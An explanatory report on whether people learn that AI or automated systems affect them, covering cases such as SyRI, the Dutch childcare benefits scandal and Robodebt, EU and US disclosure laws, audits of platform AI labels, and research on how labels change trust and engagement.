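The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the city's review did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

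The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it would not study why so few people complained or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Those recommendations probably mattered most for applicants who don't know that a tool has screened them. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

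The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect tougher enforcement under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who now runs the department. He has more money, more staff and a new research division. The firm advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. A council member has also proposed an office of AI oversight with an online complaint portal. The portal would help with the misdirected calls, but people would still need to know they had something to complain about.

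### A Dutch list of suspects

Public authorities usually have to give reasons for their decisions, but this can give a benefit claimant little advantage over a job applicant when software only selects people for investigation, as the Dutch system SyRI did. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that officials at the social affairs ministry devised SyRI in 2014 and that four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects.

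The ministry announced each SyRI project in the online version of the official gazette, but local authorities had no duty to tell residents that they were analysing the neighbourhood, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. An agency could not penalise people simply because SyRI had flagged them. This gave them some protection, but it also meant that a flagged person might notice only an inspector asking questions. If the inspector cleared them, they would have had no decision to appeal.

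Civil rights groups challenged SyRI instead. The Hague District Court's judgment, *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020), names five organisations and two individuals as claimants. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the groups did not have to find residents whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. The applicants suing Workday, by contrast, must each show that its AI processed their application. Privacy First, one of the claimants in the Dutch case, says that Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

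In February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government had kept the risk model secret, and the judges held that nobody could adequately verify how the system worked. That secrecy helped the claimants win their challenge to the legislation, though it would probably have defeated a single claimant trying to show that SyRI had misjudged her. The government did not appeal.

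### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulent childcare benefit claims between 2005 and 2019 and demanded the full allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros. The parents knew a decision had been made about them, but many did not know why the authority had picked them out. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the model had scored them so highly. These officials therefore could not have given the reason to a parent who asked for it.

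Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that the tax authority was stopping payments to many parents who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman investigated and published a critical report in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then kept asking for documents. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

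The model was only part of the problem. The group of parents that González Pérez represented came under suspicion through an investigation of their childminding agency. Until 2019, the highest administrative court also accepted the tax authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's allowance over a small error. A parent who had known all about the model in 2015 could have complained of discrimination, which would have mattered a great deal, but she might still have lost her appeal over the money.

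### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used such simple arithmetic that few people would call it AI. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If people did not supply other evidence, the government spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what they had earned in each one.

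Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Based on that average, she appeared to have A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight when she had earned nothing, and so to owe a debt. She could disprove the debt with payslips, but only if she still had them several years later.

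Recipients knew about the debts, but the early letters did not explain the averaging clearly. People worked it out partly by comparing cases, and at the end of 2016 they began to share their stories online under #NotMyDebt. Journalists reported the error, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averaging to claim debts. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not rely on his reasoning.

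Victoria Legal Aid took the case of Deanna Amato, a local government employee, to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The court later estimated that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

Robodebt is good evidence that knowing about a system isn't enough. Newspapers had explained the method by early 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years because the people who could stop it did not want to. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the recipients had gained a good deal of epistemic access but still had very little causal power. They could get one debt corrected by providing payslips, but stopping the averaging took a lawsuit.

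### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people several ways to find out about a system. An organisation must disclose when it makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated means, and must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person can usually ask for a human to review the decision, and can contest it. Anyone, including a job applicant who only suspects that a system was used, may also ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them, which can include a score. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

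The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

In 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency wanted to protect trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interests against the agency's. The phone company had told her that her credit standing was the problem,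 so she knew what to ask about, unlike an applicant who never hears back.

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Organisations that use such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so an employer could not avoid it just by having a recruiter look at the system's ranking.

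People will have to wait for most of this. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little practical use before then. (Chatbots and AI-generated content come under separate disclosure rules.)

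The little evidence on how often people use such rights suggests that few do. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten Europeans had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. The share who had actually used it may be even lower, since some respondents may have counted any argument with a computerised service.

Few requests may mean that people are content, find the procedure too tiresome, or don't know about the system. The notice is supposed to rule out the last of these, but a person who never receives one won't know that she has a right to an explanation in her case. Organisations can help. In 2023, Uber and Ola drivers supported by a union and a data rights group won a ruling from an Amsterdam appeals court that entitled them to more information about automated decisions affecting their work. But a driver who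 suddenly can't log in at least knows that something happened, while a person affected by an undisclosed system may not.

### Errors that one person cannot see

Some faults show only when people compare results. *Be careful; things can be worse than they appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three booking websites. Poor and middling hotels scored up to 37% higher on Booking.com than on the other sites. Guests there could not give a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10, which raised the lowest scores. A guest who gives the lowest possible marks has a small advantage in noticing this, because she knows what she entered.

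The researchers also found 162 guests who had discovered the problem without being told about it. Many had noticed that the site displayed a higher score than they thought they had given. Some tried to work out how the site calculated the score, and others used their review to warn readers about the rating instead of describing the room. These guests could notice the problem because they expected a certain score and could see that the published one was different.

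The review site Yelp moves some reviews to a separate page, but a logged-in reviewer still sees her own review in its usual place, which makes comparison harder. For *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms*, Eslami and colleagues (2019) examined online discussions by 242 users and interviewed 15 others. A tool showed the interviewees which of their reviews Yelp had filtered. People's opinions of the filter depended partly on whether they gained from it. Some interviewees planned to write future reviews to suit the algorithm, while others said they would leave Yelp. The business owners in the discussions could be helpful critics of the filter, but they had an interest in which reviews it removed.

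Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe "everyday algorithm auditing", in which someone notices a problem and draws attention to it, and others propose and test explanations. This sometimes leads to a remedy. In September 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photographs seemed to favour white faces. They posted long images with a white face at one end and a black face at the other, then swapped the positions and compared the previews.

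Those tests were persuasive but haphazard, since people are most likely to share striking results. They still led Twitter to run its own analysis, which found a smaller bias in the same direction, with a difference of four percentage points in favour of white people over black people and eight in favour of women over men. In 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically in its phone app.

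This worked because anyone could upload a picture and see the result within seconds. A job applicant could try something similar by sending an employer two versions of her résumé, but she might wait six weeks for two identical rejections, and she would be running the test with a real application. Users can audit a system well when they can see its output, repeat it and show it to others, but they cannot do this with most systems that decide about jobs and benefits.

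### Registers and people who check for others

People can also find out that a system exists from a public register of algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. According to a city spokesperson cited in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the March 2026 list documented a record number of tools. State auditors had criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, so it is hard to know whether a longer list means more AI or better reporting.

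New York State began a similar inventory, but journalists at New York Focus found that several high-profile AI programmes were missing from it, as News From The States reported. The state's definition of AI was broad enough to include tools that help determine eligibility for benefits. An incomplete inventory can mislead people much as a missing notice can, because a claimant who finds nothing listed may conclude that no software was involved.

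Registers are probably more useful to people who investigate for a living than to claimants. Few claimants will read one before they open a letter about their benefits, but a lawyer with ten similar clients might. She can learn from an entry which tool to ask about and which office runs it, but not whether that tool processed a particular client's claim. For that she still needs the client's file.

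Regulators and auditors can get internal records that users cannot, but they may still lack the access they need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave it to the auditor to decide how to access a hiring algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the supplier's code and training data. Without that access, an auditor can calculate how many women a tool advanced but may not be able to explain why.

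Delegated oversight can help people who don't know a system exists, but it is less able to supply missing facts about them. Civil rights groups ended SyRI on behalf of people who may never have heard of it. But only the Robodebt recipient could say which weeks she had worked, and only the parent knew what she had paid the childminder. An auditor who finds that a tool is fair on average also has no reason to reopen the file of one applicant whose résumé it misread.

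A successful collective challenge can sometimes help people who never complained. In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million in debts that it had calculated by averaging income. It could do so because it had a record of every debt and who owed it. A court that ruled against a hiring tool could order something similar only if someone had kept a record of the applicants the tool ranked.

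## From legal duty to a notice that someone sees

Most of the people in those cases learned about the software long after it had affected them. Lawmakers in Europe, China and a growing number of US states now want companies to tell people about AI when it affects them. Such a duty helps only if companies obey it and the people affected see and understand the notice.

### Who must tell whom

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and for deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots and other conversational systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. They must also put machine-readable marks in the text, pictures, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers that use AI to read people's emotions or sort people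 by physical features must tell those people. They must also visibly label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures, audio or video that people could mistake for genuine.

People must receive this information by the time they first encounter the system or its output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The other duties were not delayed.

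These rules don't cover much of the undisclosed AI that people encounter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude recommender systems, spam filters and background decision software from the chatbot rule. So Facebook doesn't have to announce its filter under Article 50, and the job applicant has to wait until the postponed high-risk duties apply. The chatbot rule also applies only when the AI communicates with a person directly, so it doesn't cover a doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply. A news publisher can leave out the label if an editor has reviewed the substance of the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

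A platform that only hosts other people's AI content isn't a deployer either. Its duties come from an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, explain that this law lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one possible measure. The Commission expects platforms to use such marks, but the law doesn't directly require them.

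China puts more of the duty on platforms. Its labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to add both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with it). People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and label the post. The label's wording gives viewers some idea of how sure the platform is. If the metadata is missing but the uploader has declared the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only found traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

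California's 2019 bot law is much narrower. It prohibits people from using an undisclosed bot online to deceive someone into a purchase or to influence a vote. The state's newer AI Transparency Act covers generated pictures, video and audio. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), the act requires AI providers to embed hidden marks and offer an optional visible label, so whoever makes the picture decides whether to label it visibly.

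Twelve US states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might a friend. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. Some states require this notice at the start of a conversation and others require reminders during long ones, often with stricter rules for children. Washington goes furthest by requiring providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

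Someone who downloads a companion app usually knows it's AI, although a reminder may still help a lonely or distressed person late in a long conversation. People are more likely to mistake AI for a human on a company's helpline, but all of these laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes.

### When AI counts as obvious

Under Article 50, a provider doesn't have to tell people that they are talking to AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". California's companion chatbot law similarly requires operators to give its general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human.

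Such exemptions assume that people recognise AI reliably and that companies can predict when they will. The experiments on recognition give little support for either assumption, especially when people had no warning that AI might be involved. A test based on the average person also overlooks the minority who don't recognise the AI. If nine people in ten recognise a chatbot, it counts as obvious, and the tenth person doesn't get the notice they needed.

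The European Commission tries to prevent this by reading the exemption narrowly. It says the exemption should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left", and that people's general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean they recognise one when they meet it. Coding assistants for professional developers and computer-controlled characters in single-player games qualify, but help-desk chatbots and lifelike robot pets do not. If the users are likely to include children or elderly people who would find the AI less obvious, the company can't rely on the exemption.

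On this reading, the exemption would do little harm. But the guidelines aren't binding, and each company is the first to judge whether its own chatbot is obviously an AI. A company that expects to lose sales when customers learn about the AI has a strong reason to decide that it is obvious.

### Four probabilities

Even a company that obeys the law may have little effect on what people do. One way to see why is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in between:

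P(action) = P(labelled) × P(noticed | labelled) × P(understood | noticed) × P(action | understood)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the share of labelled items whose label the viewer notices. An action can be as small as looking for another source. Suppose, as an invented example, that platforms label 30% of the AI items that people see. Viewers notice 40% of those labels, understand 70% of the ones they notice, and act on 10% of the ones they understand:

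0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0084

People would act on 84 of every 10,000 AI items. If platforms labelled every item and nothing else changed, the number would rise to 280, which is still less than 3%.

A low result isn't necessarily a failure, because most AI pictures don't call for any action. Someone who saw 100 such items would also have a 57% chance of acting at least once, if her responses were independent. A more serious problem is that one average can hide large differences between items. If platforms mostly label posts whose makers are open about using AI, the posts most likely to deceive people get much less protection than the formula implies.

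The next section covers what people do after they understand a label. Of the other three terms, the first has by far the best evidence.

### How much AI content gets a label

Auditors can upload their own AI pictures and videos, knowing that each one should get a label, or look for AI content that other people have posted. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, used the first method in October 2025 and again in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues used both in August and September 2026.

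| Audit | Material | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% on each |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on YouTube | about 50% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on TikTok | about 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | 105 test images on Instagram | 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |
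| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky topics, posted by others | 33% |

Platforms seem to be getting better at labelling. Instagram labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 images in March, all made with tools from Google, Meta or OpenAI. In September it labelled all five of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with those companies' tools, and 14 of their 17 files overall. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, even though five files is a very small sample.

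Progress has not been steady, though. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March. In September, YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, and TikTok missed an image and a video from OpenAI. All three files contained standard signals that identified them as AI-made.

To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words connected with risky subjects, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five words connected with AI. Three of the researchers then judged which posts in a random sample of 500 were deepfakes under the Commission's definition. They found 75, including 43 from the searches on risky subjects. Only 14 of those 43 had a platform's AI label.

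The sample included so few deepfakes that the true rate for posts of this kind could plausibly be anything from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the researchers had found no clear signs of AI in them. The sample therefore can't show how often platforms label fakes good enough to fool experts.

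The gap between 61% for test uploads and 33% for risky deepfakes is in the expected direction, because the researchers left the identifying signals in their files, while someone who wants to deceive people can remove them. Platforms also remove many of the signals. When the researchers downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals had gone, although Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still recognise some files. A picture that one platform has labelled may therefore reach the next with far fewer signals for its software to detect.

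Earlier audits found similar gaps. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics reported that 58% of the AI content in its first TikTok sample had no label, and 41% in its second. TikTok had told regulators that it labelled more than four million AI videos within a year, but it is impossible to judge that figure without knowing how many AI videos the company failed to label.

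All these audits cover pictures and videos. They do not measure how often companies disclose a chatbot or a machine-written article, and the first term could be quite different for those.

### Whether anyone notices

A labelled post doesn't always have a visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that every label on TikTok and X appeared directly with the post, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Across the four platforms, between 20% and 50% of the AI content on risky subjects had a label or another visible sign of AI. If Instagram's 60% applies to such posts, between 12% and 30% of them would show a label to a person scrolling past. Meta (2025) announced that it would put "AI info" for some advertisements in a three-dot menu, where few people are likely to look unless they already have a question.

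Only around 0.006% of users engaged with Meta's AI labels. Michael Wessel, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, cites this figure in Sørensen's article *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. The underlying numbers come from Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), which covers 29 days in October 2024.

| | Label views | Label actions | Actions per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | 0.007% |
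| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | 0.006% |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | 0.3% |

The 0.006% figure is the number of actions, such as clicking on a label to learn more, divided by the number of times a label appeared. It isn't a share of users, and Meta doesn't report how many people the numbers cover. If two billion people used Instagram that month, each saw about 500 labels on average, and as many as 3% of them could have clicked on one, which is still a small minority but 500 times the quoted figure.

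The figure is also a poor measure of how often people notice the label. Meta counts a view whenever the app renders the label, whether or not anyone looks at it. A person who reads "AI info", decides not to trust the picture and scrolls on has used the label as intended, but she doesn't count as having taken an action. The share of labels that people notice could be far higher than 0.006%, but these data are not enough to estimate how much higher.

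People can miss a label even under good conditions, as six of Prajod and colleagues' 40 readers did. Almost half the British adults who saw a labelled AI picture still said AI had not made it, though some of them may have seen the label and not believed it. People scrolling through a feed are probably less attentive than participants in an experiment. To estimate the second term reliably, researchers would need to track people's eyes on an ordinary feed or ask them afterwards which labels they remember.

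Platforms can make labels easier to notice. In May 2026, YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content on long videos to directly below the player, above the description. On Shorts, its brief vertical videos, the label now appears over the video. Labels for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content stay in the expanded description.

YouTube began to detect AI content automatically in the same month. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of labelled posts rose sharply among videos uploaded from July 2026, and suggest that the new system may be the reason. Automatic detection affects the first term of the formula, and the new position affects the second. A viewer who sees more labels on YouTube than a year ago can't tell which change caused the increase, and a rise in labels doesn't show that people notice a larger share of them.

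Larger labels have a limit too, because people learn to ignore notices that appear everywhere. In its guidelines, the Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks companies to adapt notices to the situation. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a chatbot that gives financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. The Commission also rules out notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, which would exclude the kind of consent Facebook's researchers relied on.

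### What the words convey

In May 2024 Meta began to label pictures "Made with AI". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of its creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". According to a Meta help page, a photo tool that uses AI to adjust an image's size or colour can leave the kind of signal that Meta's systems look for.

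The old wording was sometimes wrong. The new wording, "AI info", is more accurate because it claims less, but it can refer to a photograph edited with an AI tool or to a depiction of a battle that never happened. A viewer who notices it still doesn't know which she is looking at.

People also fill in what a short label leaves out. LeeYouk cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. It also describes how Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. A warning that something may be false is more useful to viewers, but it requires the platform to judge the claim as well as the picture.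 Viewers left to infer falsehood from an AI label can get it wrong, as in the Höltervennhoff experiment, where people who saw AI labels also rejected more of the true claims.

More detailed disclosures may help. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators could say why they had used AI and mark the parts of a picture that it had changed. Fifteen viewers each judged nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the disclosures to assess the posts, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, because an uploader can be honest about her editing and still be wrong about the war. But the audience was small, and it was unusually attentive because its members had agreed to examine posts.

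Chatbot notices can be just as vague. The Commission considers the word "assistant" too ambiguous. It also considers "this system uses LLMs" inadequate because the phrase names a technology without saying that the user isn't talking to a person.

None of these studies supports a particular value for the third term, and the 70% in the example could be much too high or too low. The value depends on how much a person has to understand. Most people who read "AI-generated" probably understand that a machine was involved, but far fewer may realise that the label doesn't indicate whether the content is true, or that an unlabelled picture could also be AI-made.

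### Reasons to keep quiet

People who have to disclose that they used AI often lose trust by doing so. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people consistently had less trust in users who disclosed than in those who did not. The users included professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, and the tasks ranged from writing messages to analysis and art.

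Schilke and Reimann explain this loss of trust mainly by legitimacy, meaning whether people see the use of AI as a proper way to do the job. The loss persisted when they reworded the disclosure and when people already knew about the AI. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a professor would still lose trust if she explained that her university required the disclosure. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some.

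Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 16. On average, she keeps more trust by staying quiet unless her chance of being caught is above 62.5%. Most readers can barely tell AI text from human text, so her real chance may be much lower.

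One of the creators LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator did not disclose this, partly because the edits seemed minor and partly for fear that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was machine-made and scroll past. Platforms have a similar motive, because they earn money from engagement, which tends to fall when posts carry AI labels. Wessel thinks many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook. He may be right, but they could also be trying to keep the screen tidy.

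### A model of hiding and disclosing

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) gives an economic model of the consultant's calculation, set on a platform such as YouTube. Each creator publishes one item and can make it without AI, use AI and disclose that, or use AI and hide that.

Human work has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. AI work has a quality of v and costs only δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue, and its software recognises AI content with probability β. When viewers see an AI label, they value the item at a fraction f of its quality, and f differs between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI, viewers reduce the value again by a factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The creator's expected profits are:

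- **No AI:** 1 − r − c
- **AI, disclosed:** (1 − r)fv − δc
- **AI, hidden:** (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

AI work costs the same to make whether or not the creator discloses it, so her choice depends only on revenue. Wu and colleagues use a detection rate of 0.6 and a trust factor of 0.8 in their illustrations. If we also assume that AI work is as good as human work (v = 1) and that viewers keep 70% of their interest when they see a label, disclosure earns her 0.70 before the platform's share. Hiding the AI earns her 1 when the software misses it and 0.56 when it doesn't, or about 0.74 on average, so she hides it. A penalty of 0.1 each time the software detects hidden AI lowers that average to about 0.68, and she does better to disclose.

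When all three choices occur, creators whose viewers dislike AI most avoid it, those whose viewers hardly mind disclose that they use it, and those in between hide it. Among creators who use AI, those who hide it therefore tend to have viewers who would care more about knowing.

The platform decides whether to require disclosure and how large a penalty to set. Wu and colleagues find that requiring disclosure raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. Creators as a group always earn less under the requirement. Once AI content is very good, the platform does best with no penalty, and more accurate detection reduces its profit, because every additional label makes valuable content less attractive.

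A requirement without a penalty would still have some effect. In the model, with the same example values and AI so good that every creator uses it, about 23% of creators would disclose and the software would catch 60% of the rest. Labels would then appear on 69% of items, compared with 60% if the platform relied on software alone. A government that forced such a platform to adopt a disclosure rule, but left the penalties to the platform, might raise the share of labeled items by only nine percentage points.

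The model is a theoretical analysis of incentives and uses no data on real creators. It assumes that viewers never prefer labelled AI content, although some advertisements have done better with an AI disclosure. It also assumes that when the software wrongly flags human work, the creator can clear their name at no cost. Each creator publishes only once, so the model leaves out long-term reputation, which might make hiding AI riskier in reality. The conclusion about detection depends less on these assumptions, because any platform that loses money on each label has a reason not to look too hard for AI content.

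### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce most of these duties. Article 50 has applied for four months, its marking rule has covered older systems only since 2 December 2026, and nine of the twelve state companion chatbot laws have not yet taken effect. Colorado's law takes effect in 2027, and the state's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026.

National authorities do most of the enforcement in the EU. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling can expect authorities to focus on whether the company follows the code, while companies that don't sign may face more requests for information.

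Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but people who receive no notice may not know that one was due, as with New York City's hiring law. European authorities can also investigate without a complaint. Disclosure is one of the easier duties to test, since an official can call a helpline and listen for the notice, or upload AI-generated pictures as the auditors did.

Published data are less useful. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to pick out decisions to label AI content. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media, which accounted for about 9% of its reported decisions. In nearly all of those cases, Instagram had removed the content or shown it to fewer people.

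The researchers also checked whether the 75 deepfakes in their sample were still online two to four weeks after collection. Four were gone, including two that had been labelled, and it is unclear whether the platforms or the uploaders removed them. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

An authority may sometimes have nobody to fine under the AI Act. Suppose a company's image generator correctly marks a fake photograph of a flood, and a man takes a screenshot, which loses the metadata, and posts it for fun. He doesn't have to label it because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, and the platform isn't a deployer because it only hosts the picture. Thousands of people could then see an unlabelled deepfake even though everyone involved had complied with Article 50.

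## What people do after they are told

Suppose a woman notices an AI label under a video of a flooded street and understands what it means. She might look for a news report about the flood or, if she lives nearby, comment that the street is dry. She might tell the app to stop showing her such videos, or report this one to the platform. She might also just decide not to "like" it.

Checking, correcting, refusing and complaining all count as oversight, because each can catch an error or change what happens next. Withholding a like may reduce how far a post spreads, but it hardly counts, because people withhold likes from true posts as well as false ones. A change of opinion doesn't count until somebody acts on it. Researchers have mostly measured likes, clicks and opinions, which are easier to record. The most direct evidence on checking is the small experiment in which readers looked up the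 source of more articles after a disclosure, but the order of the sessions could explain much of that result.

### Likes

In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared how people responded to TikTok posts before and after the app began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that the analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8% and combined engagement, such as comments and shares, by about 7%.

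Creators decide whether to obey the rule, so the posts with a disclosure may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers also ran eight experiments in which they controlled who saw a disclosure, and the effects were in the same direction. In the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, Carney et al. attribute the drop to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond viewers feel with a creator. They ruled out worries about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. Viewers thought creators who used AI had made less effort, and the drop disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take some skill to use.

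So when people withhold a like, they seem to be judging mostly the creator's effort. That is a reasonable thing to care about, but it gives little protection against false content. Someone who fakes a flood with a tool that takes a lot of effort to use might lose no likes.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports much larger effects from two online experiments, in which 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles. Sørensen reports that emotional engagement with posts meant to stir feelings, such as an influencer's sunset, was about 46 percentage points lower when they were labeled as AI-generated and 24 points lower when they were labeled as only AI-enhanced. For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

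The comparison exaggerates what an AI label would do on an ordinary feed, because the other posts in these experiments were labeled as human-made. Real feeds rarely use that label, and some of the gap may come from the reassurance it gives. But the TikTok figure probably understates the effect on people who see the disclosure, since it includes everyone who missed it. If only one viewer in five noticed, a 7% drop overall would mean a 35% drop among those who did.

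In another experiment, Gamage and colleagues tested label designs on 911 people for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes their finding that "having labels did not significantly change [user] engagement behaviors". This doesn't contradict the TikTok result, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a similar effect. If 30% of people would like a certain post, a label reduced this by 7%, to about 28%, and each person judged one post, researchers would need roughly 7,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

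### Clicks and purchases

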